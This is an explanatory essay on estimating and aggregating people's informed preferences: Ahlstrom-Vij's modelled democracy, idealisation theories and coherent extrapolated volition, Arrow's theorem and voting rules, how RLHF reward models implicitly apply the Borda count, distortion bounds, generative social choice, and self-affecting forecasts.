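*The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) reviews several real studies that found shifts of a similar size. In Althaus's analysis of American surveys, total support for a policy moved by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the average effect on an individual was 12.8 points. The totals moved less because some individual shifts cancelled out. An informed public would be more dovish but more interventionist on foreign policy, less conservative on the environment and equal rights, and more conservative on moral questions and the limits of government.

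Fully informing voters would change election results less often. Bartels studied six American presidential elections and estimated that incumbents did almost five percentage points better, and Democrats almost two, than they would have with fully informed voters, but that the same candidate would have won each time. Knowledge can affect the result in more ways in countries with more parties, and similar studies found that fully informed voters would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

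These are estimates of what would happen. The political scientist Robert Erikson was unconvinced by Althaus's results, according to *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*.

### Modelled democracy

Ahlstrom-Vij, a philosopher, proposes using enlightened preferences to decide elections. Instead of marking a ballot, every voter would have a long interview about their political preferences and take a knowledge test. A statistical model would then estimate how each person would have voted if fully informed, and the total of these estimates would decide the result. He calls this modelled democracy. His argument has six main premises:

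1. Most citizens know little about politics, and their ignorance leads to worse collective decisions.
2. Giving knowledgeable people more votes would be illegitimate, because others could reasonably object that the educated share biases of their own.
3. A statistical model can estimate what each person would prefer if they were informed but otherwise unchanged.
4. In politics, people's real preferences are their informed ones.
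5. Rule by the people is valuable because it makes government follow their preferences, and voting is only a means to that end.
6. Nobody could reasonably object to an election that counts everyone's informed preferences.

He concludes that modelled democracy could legitimately solve the problem of ignorance without taking away anyone's vote. He describes the argument as a pilot study, which supports investigating the idea further but not adopting it in any country.

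To show how this might work, Ahlstrom-Vij used a 2017 survey in which British people reported how they had voted in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Among the 1,467 people with complete answers, 49.4 percent had voted Remain. Setting everyone's knowledge score to the maximum raised this to 54.5 percent, enough to reverse the result in this group. The figure was 55 percent when he also allowed for informed people who would not vote.

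### Is it really the knowledge?

The third premise depends on whether learning more would make people think like those who already know more. In the town with the driving charge, perhaps many well-informed people without degrees follow local politics because they cycle to work, and support the charge for the same reason. If cycling explains half of the estimated 20-point rise among people without degrees, teaching everyone the facts would raise this group's support to only 50 percent. Support in the whole town would then be 48 percent, still short of a majority.

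The philosopher David Estlund raised this kind of worry about education, which may correlate with other characteristics that affect people's views. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that researchers can add a missing characteristic to the model if critics can name it, and that critics who can't are objecting only to the possibility of bias. By that standard, no election would be legitimate, because an unknown factor might have distorted it.

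This is a fair answer to a purely hypothetical objection, but it is not always clear which characteristics belong in the model. Ahlstrom-Vij tried three versions of his referendum model:

| Characteristics held constant | Informed support for Remain | Change from actual support |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic characteristics only | 55.7% | +6.3 points |
| The same, plus party and union membership | 54.5% | +5.1 points |
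| The same, plus authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | +2.5 points |

Remain wins in all three, which Ahlstrom-Vij takes as a sign that the result is robust. But including authoritarian attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and tougher sentences, halves the effect. If people with these attitudes tend both to avoid political news and to vote Leave, leaving the attitudes out of the model wrongly attributes their effect to ignorance. But if learning about politics makes people less authoritarian, including them hides part of the effect of knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij finds the second possibility more plausible, but a single survey cannot show which is right. He suggests averaging several reasonable models, which would reduce the influence of any one choice but would not remove an error that they all share.

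The referendum model also lists no interaction terms, so it assumes that knowledge moves every kind of voter towards Remain. It could not have detected a group that knowledge moves towards Leave.

### Which facts count

In the referendum study, people counted as fully informed if they got the top score on four questions about politics. The survey had asked six, but two were too easy to be useful. A quiz this short can still be a reasonable way to identify people who follow politics, even if the particular facts it covers are unimportant. Delli Carpini and Keeter found that people who know a lot about one area of politics usually know a lot about others, and that scores on as few as five questions correlate with interviewers' judgments of how well informed people are.

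This is less reassuring when the outcome depends on a particular kind of knowledge. The facts that matter for the driving charge are about air pollution, bus times and trade in the town's shops. Someone who can name government ministers may know more about all of these, or may have read a lot about pollution and nothing about the shops.

Ahlstrom-Vij also considers the objection that a quiz measures only technical knowledge and misses other kinds, such as knowing what it is like to go hungry for days. He replies that the model holds income and race constant, so people keep what they have learned from their own experience. But the model doesn't give that experience to anyone else. It sets a wealthy voter's knowledge of political facts to the maximum and leaves her understanding of poverty unchanged. The informed majority could be different if the model gave everyone different knowledge.

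### Real preferences and actual votes

To support his fourth premise, Ahlstrom-Vij imagines someone choosing between two economic policies that are identical except that one greatly reduces immigration. She picks the one that reduces immigration because she wrongly believes it will help the economy. When she discovers her mistake, she regrets her choice and says it was not really what she wanted. He argues that this regret differs from what she feels about other people who supported the policy, because she let herself down by acting against her own real preference.

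The example shows that her choice did not serve her goal of a stronger economy, but not that she never preferred the policy. People can feel a special regret about their own actions even when they did what they preferred. Someone who gets a tattoo at 20 and hates it at 40 may feel this regret, even though the tattoo was exactly what he wanted at 20. If she had favoured less immigration for its own sake, learning about its economic effects might not have changed her mind.

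Even if real preferences are informed ones, it is a problem that the model replaces informed people's own votes with estimates. Suppose Priya answers every knowledge question correctly and votes Leave. If the formula gives people with her characteristics and a perfect score a 70 percent chance of voting Remain, she counts as 0.7 of a vote for Remain and 0.3 of a vote for Leave. A neighbour with the same characteristics and score who voted Remain counts in the same way. Each woman's own vote affects the result only by slightly changing the formula, as everyone's does.

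The designers could fix this by counting the actual votes of people with perfect scores and estimating only everyone else's. But then only well-informed people would choose for themselves, which is close to the privilege that the second premise rules out.

Ahlstrom-Vij expects people to accept the results because they will have had a long conversation about their views and received feedback on what they know. He cites research showing that people are more willing to obey a decision they disagree with if they feel someone listened to them. That may hold when people can follow how their interview affects the outcome, but it is less likely to hold when a majority votes for one side and the other wins because of a model with 67 estimated parameters, as in the referendum example.

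### Deliberative polling

Deliberative polls avoid some of these problems by informing real people, who discuss the issue in small groups between two surveys.

Suppose 400 residents take part in a deliberative poll about the driving charge. At the start, 176 of them (44 percent) support it. By the end, 60 opponents have come to support it and 20 supporters have turned against it, so support is 216, or 54 percent. Because the organisers surveyed the same people before and after, differences between people, such as whether they cycle to work, cannot explain the change. The margin of error on the ten-point rise is also smaller, at about four points instead of the seven or so they would get from two separate samples of 400. To rule out the effect of something in the news, they could survey a similar group at the same times without giving it any information or discussion.

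Ahlstrom-Vij prefers the statistical method because, as Althaus argued, being informed requires not only good information but also ways of thinking and background knowledge that take more than a couple of days to acquire. If the model predicted 54 percent support and a deliberative poll found 46, both could be right, because the model describes people who have followed politics for years and the poll describes people after a weekend of study. But the poll would be better evidence that information changes minds, because it would have recorded people changing their minds.

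The organisers of a deliberative poll choose the information and the questions. Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants can usually decide only between options that someone else has defined. In the town, they might have to accept or reject a $5 charge even if, after two days of discussion, most of them would prefer cheaper buses.

### Simulating deliberation

Some researchers hope that computers could produce the results of deliberation without gathering people in a room. Revel and Pénigaud cite a 2025 proposal by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues to simulate citizens' assemblies and use the outcomes to align powerful AI systems with human values. Fish and colleagues (2023) and Tessler and colleagues (2024) keep the real participants. In their systems, a language model writes statements that might express a group's shared view, and uses what each member has already said to predict how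 that person would rate them.

A simulated assembly must start with realistic opinions, which synthetic respondents often lack. Unlike a synthetic poll, it must also change those opinions the way real arguments would. A language model might be too easily persuaded, or might give every participant the same sensible conclusion.

Researchers testing a simulation against a real deliberative poll would need to check how well it predicts changes in opinion, as well as how many people's final opinions it gets right. In the poll about the driving charge, 320 of the 400 participants ended with the opinion they started with. A simulation that predicted no change would be right about 80 percent of the participants but would miss everyone who changed their mind.

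Even if a simulation accurately estimated the town's considered judgment, the residents would miss the benefit of considering the question themselves. Revel and Pénigaud want tools for collective judgment to meet what they call the reflective criterion, meaning that individuals should think through their aspirations among many conflicting values, which no citizen does in a simulation.

### What is good for a person

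According to full-information theories of a person's good, satisfying people's informed preferences makes their lives go better. Ahlstrom-Vij does not make this claim. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not be good for her. Conversely, someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it but would love it if he tried it.

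Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that people acquainted with two pleasures were the best judges of which was more valuable. Philosophers including Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton developed or endorsed versions of it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarises Railton's version as the view that something is good for me if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it.

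The phrase "want me to want" matters because a fully informed Priya would already speak Portuguese and have no use for a class. But she could still want the actual Priya, who doesn't speak it, to want to go. Shemmer objects that it may be irrational for a person to acquire the desire her informed self recommends. She could reasonably acquire it only on the basis of information she can receive and understand, which limits what her informed self could reasonably want her to want.

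David Enoch has asked why these theories use informed desires at all. People put new batteries in a watch because there is a correct time and they want the watch to show it. But according to these theories, things are good for a person only because of her desires, so it isn't obvious why correcting those desires should be an improvement.

Sobel replies that information shows people what they are actually choosing. A company testing which ice cream someone likes best might vary the order of the samples and have her cleanse her palate between them, so that she reacts to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used that morning. It does this without any view about which flavour she ought to prefer. Similarly, the woman's desire to marry is a response to an imagined marriage, and better information would let her respond to the real one.

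### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to all of humanity. He asked what a superintelligent AI should do if researchers could make it reliably pursue the goal they gave it. He thought it dangerous for programmers to choose a list of moral principles, because they might leave something out or get something wrong. He proposed that the AI instead work out what people would want under better conditions and act on the parts where their wishes agreed.

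Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. He says Fred's "volition" is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew the facts. In the full proposal, the AI would consider what people would want if they also thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further in each other's company. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, his volition may not include the murder.

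Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable. "Muddle" means a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone wants a banana only until he has one. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept the point about the boxes at once, but he might find the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred incomprehensible.

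Combining people's volitions would take into account how strong and clear each wish was, as well as how many people held it. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen, so that an incomprehensible future self could more easily warn people against an action than order them to take one. By the time Yudkowsky published the essay, he had decided that the AI should not necessarily start with these rules about influence. The extrapolation was meant only as a first step, to find out what system, if any, people wanted to replace it with. If their wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI was supposed to stop safely rather than guess.

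Yudkowsky holds human beings to a stricter standard. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks a friend should accept Fred's answer, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. By this standard, a government should not use modelled democracy to overrule voters who have heard the relevant facts and still disagree.

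The proposal also faces the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because it requires an AI to separate people's values from their beliefs and errors, which behaviour alone does not allow. A reply beneath *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* imagines someone about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. The AI should keep the person's values, replace the false belief with a true one, and work out what the person would then choose. Separating the value from the mistake is easy here because everyone assumes the person does not want to be poisoned, but people may disagree about which part of a preference about immigration is the value and which is the mistake.

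### Objections to idealisation

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach was unworkable, though he later defended idealisation against Enoch. One of his objections concerns the order in which an ideal adviser experiences the lives she compares. Suppose Priya's ideal adviser has to compare life as a nun with life as a touring musician. To know what each life is really like, it seems she must experience both. But the convent may feel dull after ten years on tour, or touring may feel empty after ten years in the convent, so her verdict could depend on which came first. Making her forget one life before she begins the other would prevent this, but she would eventually have to remember both to compare them.

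The reply about bleach also answers this objection. An AI would not need to live either life, since it could have an accurate but abstract model of both and judge them by Priya's current values. First-hand experience also isn't always a better guide. A heroin addict may think heroin is wonderful, but that someone would think so after becoming addicted is no reason to give it to them. The reply works less well for experiences that would improve a person's values, because an adviser who relies on their current values may dismiss those experiences.

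Sobel also objects that an adviser used to a far better existence might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. The replies to this objection are more convincing. The adviser is supposed to know how life feels to him, so she should be able to recognise that a modest improvement would delight him. If her own existence is so much better, she could also recommend that he move towards it.

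Connie Rosati's objections are about the connection between a person and her fully informed adviser. Norlin (1995), in his review of Rosati's 1995 article, explains that the adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. For example, to understand how much a blunt woman hurts her friends, her adviser must be able to empathise with them. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care what this more sensitive adviser wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her would love it.

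Rosati also argues that the ideal adviser may be impossible. A person can choose between two flavours of ice cream without changing her personality, but a life of close attention to others and a life of cheerful insensitivity suit different kinds of people. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no stable character of her own on which to base a preference.

Norlin answers that this makes the adviser hard to imagine but does not prove that she is impossible. He suggests that the adviser could know everything the person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. She would then have less information but remain recognisable. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies instead by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, she already has a reason to listen to a kinder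 adviser, but Rosati's objection remains if she has no such wish.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the more general problem of how to choose the method of idealisation. If a novel contained no false statements but turned most of its readers into egoists, an altruist's ideal self might still have to read it to be fully informed. Afterwards the ideal self would say that the novel had opened her eyes, while the altruist would say that it had corrupted her. Letting people choose their own method doesn't solve this, because they may be undecided or choose badly. Letting their ideal selves choose is circular, because working out what those selves would choose already requires a method of idealisation.

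One response, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to imagine many versions of a person, who have learned and reflected in different ways, and have them vote or bargain in a kind of parliament. This avoids relying on a single path of learning and reflection. But the person's reflective preference then becomes an aggregate, which depends on which versions take part and on the rule for combining their preferences.

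Carlsmith considers the simpler response of accepting some vagueness. Different methods may often lead to the same answer, and when they don't, they may still rule out some of the same options. For example, hardly any version of Omar would want to spend his life eating bricks, however he reflected. Carlsmith suggests treating these imagined selves as advisers, whose views a person can take seriously without being bound by them.

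The same approach could work for a town. If support for the driving charge rises above 50 percent regardless of which facts people learn first and which reasonable model researchers use, that is good evidence of what residents would want. But if the majority depends on whether residents hear about the shops before the pollution, there is no single informed majority for a machine to discover, and someone would have to decide which order to use.

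## Combining many preferences into one

A machine can misjudge individuals, and errors in filling in missing votes can distort a total. But even a machine that knew exactly how every member of a group ranked the options would need an aggregation rule to work out what the group wants, and reasonable rules can produce different answers from the same rankings.

### One set of rankings, two winners

The canteen is holding a party for seven members of staff and will serve one dessert: apple pie (a), brownies (b) or cheesecake (c). The machine knows everyone's ranking:

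| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

Revel and Pénigaud use these rankings to show how two common rules can disagree. Under plurality, the option with the most first places wins, so apple pie wins with four. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third. Apple pie gets 8 points (4 × 2), brownies get 9 (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1) and cheesecake gets 4, so brownies win.

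Majority rule compares the options two at a time. Apple pie beats brownies four votes to three, and beats cheesecake by the same margin. An option that beats every other option in these one-on-one votes is called a Condorcet winner, after Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet.

Both results are defensible. Four of the seven people like apple pie best, and serving anything else would overrule them. But the other three like it least, and nobody ranks brownies last. The machine could know all seven rankings and still not know which consideration should count for more.

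### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority rule sometimes gives no winner. Suppose two people change their minds, so that three people now rank the desserts apple pie, brownies, cheesecake; two rank them brownies, cheesecake, apple pie; and two rank them cheesecake, apple pie, brownies. Apple pie beats brownies by five votes to two, brownies beat cheesecake by five to two, and cheesecake beats apple pie by four to three. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it can arise even when every individual is consistent.

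In a cycle, whoever sets the order of voting can decide the result. If the manager first asks the staff to choose between apple pie and brownies, and then puts the winner against cheesecake, cheesecake wins. If the first vote is between brownies and cheesecake, apple pie wins, and if it is between cheesecake and apple pie, brownies win.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no clever new rule can avoid all such problems. His theorem applies when there are at least three options and a finite number of people, two or more. It concerns rules that use only people's rankings, and in its usual modern form it sets five conditions:

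- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete collective ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow showed that no rule meets all five conditions. Majority rule fails the second because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails the fourth. If the canteen runs out of cheesecake, the Borda count for the original seven rankings gives apple pie four points and brownies three. The winner changes from brownies to apple pie, although nobody has changed how they rank the two.

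The theorem leaves open the possibility that groups have preferences. Someone who thinks one of the conditions is unreasonable can drop it and keep a rule that meets the others. The fourth condition is a common one to drop, because people's opinions of a third option may be evidence of how strongly they feel about the first two. Two people put cheesecake between brownies and apple pie, which suggests that they see a real gap between brownies and pie. But this is a crude measure of strength, since it depends on which desserts happen to be on the menu.

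### How strongly people feel

A better way to find out would be to ask. Suppose the seven people rate each dessert from 0 to 10. These three sets of ratings all fit the original rankings:

| | Four people | Two people | One person | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | a 10, b 1, c 0 | b 10, c 9, a 8 | c 10, b 9, a 8 | **64** | 33 | 28 |
| Second set | a 10, b 9, c 0 | b 10, c 5, a 0 | c 10, b 8, a 0 | 40 | **64** | 20 |
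| Third set | a 10, b 9, c 8 | b 10, c 9, a 0 | c 10, b 1, a 0 | 40 | 57 | **60** |

Any of the three desserts could have the highest total, even cheesecake, which loses under all three voting rules. More generally, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that even unlimited comparisons from a mixed population are not always enough to show which option has the highest average value.

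Adding up ratings assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's. In the third set, perhaps the cheesecake lover exaggerates, and her numbers should count for half as much. Cheesecake's total then falls to 55 and brownies' to 56.5, so brownies win. Her ranking is the same on either scale, so the choices she makes for herself wouldn't show which scale is right.

The economist Lionel Robbins made this objection in the 1930s. He argued that observation can show that a person prefers one thing to another, but not that one person's satisfaction is greater than someone else's. Economists who treat people's satisfactions as comparable are making an ethical assumption, which may be a good one but is not a scientific finding.

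John Harsanyi replied in part with a theorem in 1955. He proved that if individuals and the group all have consistent preferences about gambles, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's preferences must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to justify adding up utilities. It is a strong argument for adding, but the theorem does not supply the weights, so deciding whether the cheesecake lover counts fully or by half still requires the disputed comparison between people. Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons by imagining themselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes.

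Amartya Sen took a middle position. He showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid Arrow's problem unless those strengths can also be compared between people. But he argued that rough comparisons are often enough. We can judge without an exact scale that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost. In the second set of ratings, brownies lead by enough that they would still win if any one person's numbers counted half or double. In the third set, a small adjustment changes the winner.

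A machine could collect more evidence of how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues mention research that uses the time people take to choose, since a quick choice may indicate a strong preference. They also describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal the mix of preferences in a population. Such evidence would help a machine distinguish a mild preference from a strong one, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh one person's strong preference against another's.

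### The voting rule inside a chatbot's training

Developers of chatbots already combine many people's preferences, often without explicitly choosing a rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A program pools these choices and gives each response a score, called a reward, that predicts which response people will pick. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

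The program usually finds the scores with the logit formula, replacing the difference in value with the difference between two responses' scores. The formula is called the Bradley-Terry model in this setting. It was designed for choices that reflect a single set of values with some random noise, but these choices come from people who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the resulting scores rank responses by their Borda count.

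If a response wins more often than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering the score does. The fit is therefore best when every response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by how often they win. The Borda count gives the same ranking, because an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

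The seven rankings can serve as a check. Suppose the desserts are three chatbot responses, and the program has unlimited comparisons from the seven people, with every pair equally common:

| Response | Win rate against a | Win rate against b | Win rate against c | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | | 4/7 | 4/7 | 8/14 | 0.82 |
| b | 3/7 | | 6/7 | 9/14 | 1.02 |
| c | 3/7 | 1/7 | | 4/14 | 0 |

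Response b gets the highest score, as it does under the Borda count. The scores imply that people would pick b over a about 55 percent of the time, but only three of the seven (43 percent) would. No set of scores can match all three contests, so the program gets this one wrong to fit the others better.

A chatbot trained to maximize these scores would give response b. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda-like training favours widely acceptable responses over those that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this could be one reason some chatbots seem to give "the safe average".

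Small technical decisions can change the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce each pair of responses to a single label, the majority's choice. This turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. If response a wins two contests, b wins one and c wins none, a comes first.

The mix of responses also affects which one scores highest. If the program draws both members of each pair at random, a scores highest when c makes up less than a fifth of the draws, and b does when c makes up more. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer in slightly different words, so a batch with many near-copies of c could make b beat a without adding any information about what people think of a or b.

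People can also influence the scores by misreporting their preferences. If two of the four people who like a best pretend to like b least, b's Borda count drops from 9 to 7 and a wins with 8. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the people who train chatbots have an incentive to do this.

The Borda result assumes that the program can give each response any score. Real systems calculate scores from a response's features, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a system can sometimes rank one response below another even when everyone prefers the first, which the Borda count would never do.

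### How far training can fall short

Even if developers want the highest average satisfaction, this kind of training can fail to achieve it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grants lowers satisfaction by one point for 80 percent of users and raises it by 50 points for the other 20 percent. Mentioning them would raise average satisfaction by 9.2 points, but the chatbot would learn to leave them out.

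Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad such losses can get. They define distortion as the highest average satisfaction anyone could have achieved, divided by what a method achieves in the worst case. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and a number *β* measures how reliably people choose what satisfies them more. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

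(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^(−*β*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*β*))

when there are many possible responses. Suppose people choose a response they value at 1 over a response they value at 0 in 99 percent of cases. Then *β* is about 4.6 and the formula gives 2.34, which means that in the worst case people get only 43 percent of the satisfaction they could have had. More data of the same kind would not help, because the comparisons do not contain the missing information.

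Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average, rather than scoring responses. If there is a Condorcet winner, it always gives that response, so it chooses a for the original seven rankings. In the cycle, it would give a and c three times in seven each, and b once in seven.

Standard training is worse, with a worst-case distortion above 2.34 when it is free to choose any response. Gölz and colleagues showed only that it was at most about 5.5 at this value of *β*. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) has since lowered this limit for the Borda count to about 4.7.

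In practice, developers also keep a chatbot fairly close to its original behaviour, and this can make standard training much worse. Gölz and colleagues describe a case in which nearly all the comparisons involve a response that the chatbot can almost never give. The scores of the two responses it can give then depend on how each does against the third, and the one that satisfies people far less on average gets the higher score. In cases like this, the distortion of standard training grows exponentially with *β*, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee of 2.34.

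All of these figures describe the worst cases that mathematicians could construct. To study real preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated those of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. They calculated that standard training would leave some of these people worse off than choosing between responses at random would, and so would a system that maximized average welfare. A third system guaranteed everyone a minimum level of welfare, but raising the minimum lowered average welfare.

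They also proved that, in their model, standard training affects people's welfare exactly as if the chatbot answered each question by randomly picking one of the people who trained it and copying that person's choice. This is consistent with the Borda result because it applies to a chatbot that gives each response as often as the scores predict people would pick it, whereas a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring response chooses the Borda winner.

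Giving different groups different things can reduce the losses. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to simulate one comparison from each person. They measured distortion for the worst-served of six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and people who work from home. It averaged 1.28 when Nash learning produced one mix of coffees for everyone, and 1.08 with a method that could serve different groups different mixes. Serving all four coffees equally often, without any learning, gave 1.12, which was also better than the single mix from Nash learning. Groups can be served differently with coffee and many chatbot responses, but not when everyone must share one outcome, such as whether a town builds a tram line.

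### Several answers instead of one

A group that doesn't have to make a single choice can describe its views with several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that produces a fixed number of statements, each representing an equal share of the participants. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

Participants write their opinions in their own words. A language model then writes a statement intended to appeal as strongly as possible to 20 of them, and predicts how much each person would agree with it. The process assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted agreement, sets them aside, and repeats with everyone else until there are five statements.

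Fish and colleagues proved that this process satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation, provided that the language model writes the best possible statements and predicts people's opinions correctly. The condition fails if 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level but all rate their matched statements below it. For the seven dessert lovers and two places, apple pie and brownies would meet the condition, with four people matched to apple pie and three to brownies. Brownies and cheesecake would fail it, because the four people who like apple pie best, more than half of the group, would have nothing they like as much.

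In a trial, the researchers asked 100 Americans about abortion policy and produced five statements from their answers. They then matched each statement to 20 people from a new sample of 100, and 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one person felt less than "well" represented.

This is an impressive result on a divisive subject, but it may owe more to the language model's writing than to the voting theory. Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants gave similar ratings to statements that a language model wrote without the more elaborate process. The mathematical guarantee still matters if the aim is to protect minorities, since a simple summary isn't guaranteed to cover every large group. Five statements can show legislators how opinion on abortion divides, but legislators would still have to decide which single law to pass.

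### Does a population have a will?

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued from results like Arrow's that voting cannot reveal what the people want. Different fair rules can choose different winners from the same preferences, and politicians can exploit cycles by controlling the agenda or introducing new issues. An election result therefore reflects the rules and tactics as well as voters' preferences. Riker still valued elections because they let citizens remove bad leaders. Revel and Pénigaud cite him in arguing that the collective will is indeterminate.

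Critics reply that Riker exaggerated how often such cycles occur. If all rankings of three options were equally likely, a very large electorate would lack a Condorcet winner only about 9 percent of the time, and real opinions are far from random. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined the cycles Riker claimed to have found, including some from American politics before the Civil War, and argued that the evidence for them was poor.

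Cycles may be more common when there are many options. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that, under general assumptions about the preferences of people who train chatbots, the probability of a cycle quickly approaches one as the numbers grow. However, a cycle is less serious when it doesn't involve the top options. If three bad responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, the majority still has a clear favourite.

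There is also evidence that voting rules often agree. In a 2007 study, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues compared plurality, the Borda count and Condorcet's method using four American Psychological Association elections in which members had ranked five candidates. The three methods agreed to a surprising degree. Four elections in one professional body are a small sample, but they show that voting rules don't always conflict as they do in textbook examples.

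A third reply is that discussion can structure disagreement. Suppose a town is choosing between no driving charge, a $5 charge and a $10 charge. If residents see this as a question of how much to charge, each will have a favourite amount and like other amounts less the further they are from it. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that they cannot produce a cycle when the number of voters is odd. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) found that people's preferences became closer to single-peaked during deliberative polls, especially on issues that had received little public attention.

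These replies are convincing about cycles, but they only partly answer Riker's point about rules. The original seven rankings are single-peaked when the desserts are ordered a, b, c. They contain no cycle, and majority rule gives a clear winner, but the Borda count chooses a different one. Even if the seven people discussed desserts until each had a considered and consistent view, they might still need to choose between the two rules, and to settle that by vote they would first have to agree on how to count it.

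## Predictions that change the preferences they describe

An estimate of people's preferences can change those preferences, although aggregation rules and most estimation methods take them as given. If a newspaper reports that most residents want a new tram line, some of the others may come to want it too. A recommendation can have a similar effect on one person. Some preferences may not exist until a person has to choose.

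### Forecasts that people react to

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people act on a published forecast and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives modern examples. A platform that predicts someone will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the person more likely to watch it. This prediction is self-fulfilling, but predictions can also be self-defeating, as when an app predicts light traffic on a road and so attracts drivers to it.

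Correcting a forecast for people's reactions seems to lead to an infinite regress. Suppose that 60 percent of voters would support the tram if nobody published a forecast. The tram loses half a point for every point that a published forecast is above 50 percent, because some supporters assume it will win and stay at home. Publishing 60 percent therefore produces a result of 55. Correcting the forecast to 55 produces 57.5, and correcting it again to 57.5 produces 56.25. As Grunberg and Modigliani recall in *Reflexive Prediction*, this regress originally led people to think that correct public forecasts might be impossible.

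In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed a way out. Let *ŷ* be the published forecast and *R*(*ŷ*) the result that follows from publishing it. A forecast *y*\* is correct if it is a fixed point of *R*:

*y*\* = *R*(*y*\*)

In the tram example, *R*(*ŷ*) = 60 − 0.5 × (*ŷ* − 50), so *y*\* is about 56.7. If the newspaper publishes 56.7 percent, just enough supporters stay at home to make the forecast true.

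A fixed point always exists if *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The result cannot be below a forecast of 0 percent or above a forecast of 100 percent, so as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 percent, the result minus the forecast goes from zero or more to zero or less. Because this difference changes without jumps, it must equal zero at some forecast, which is a fixed point.

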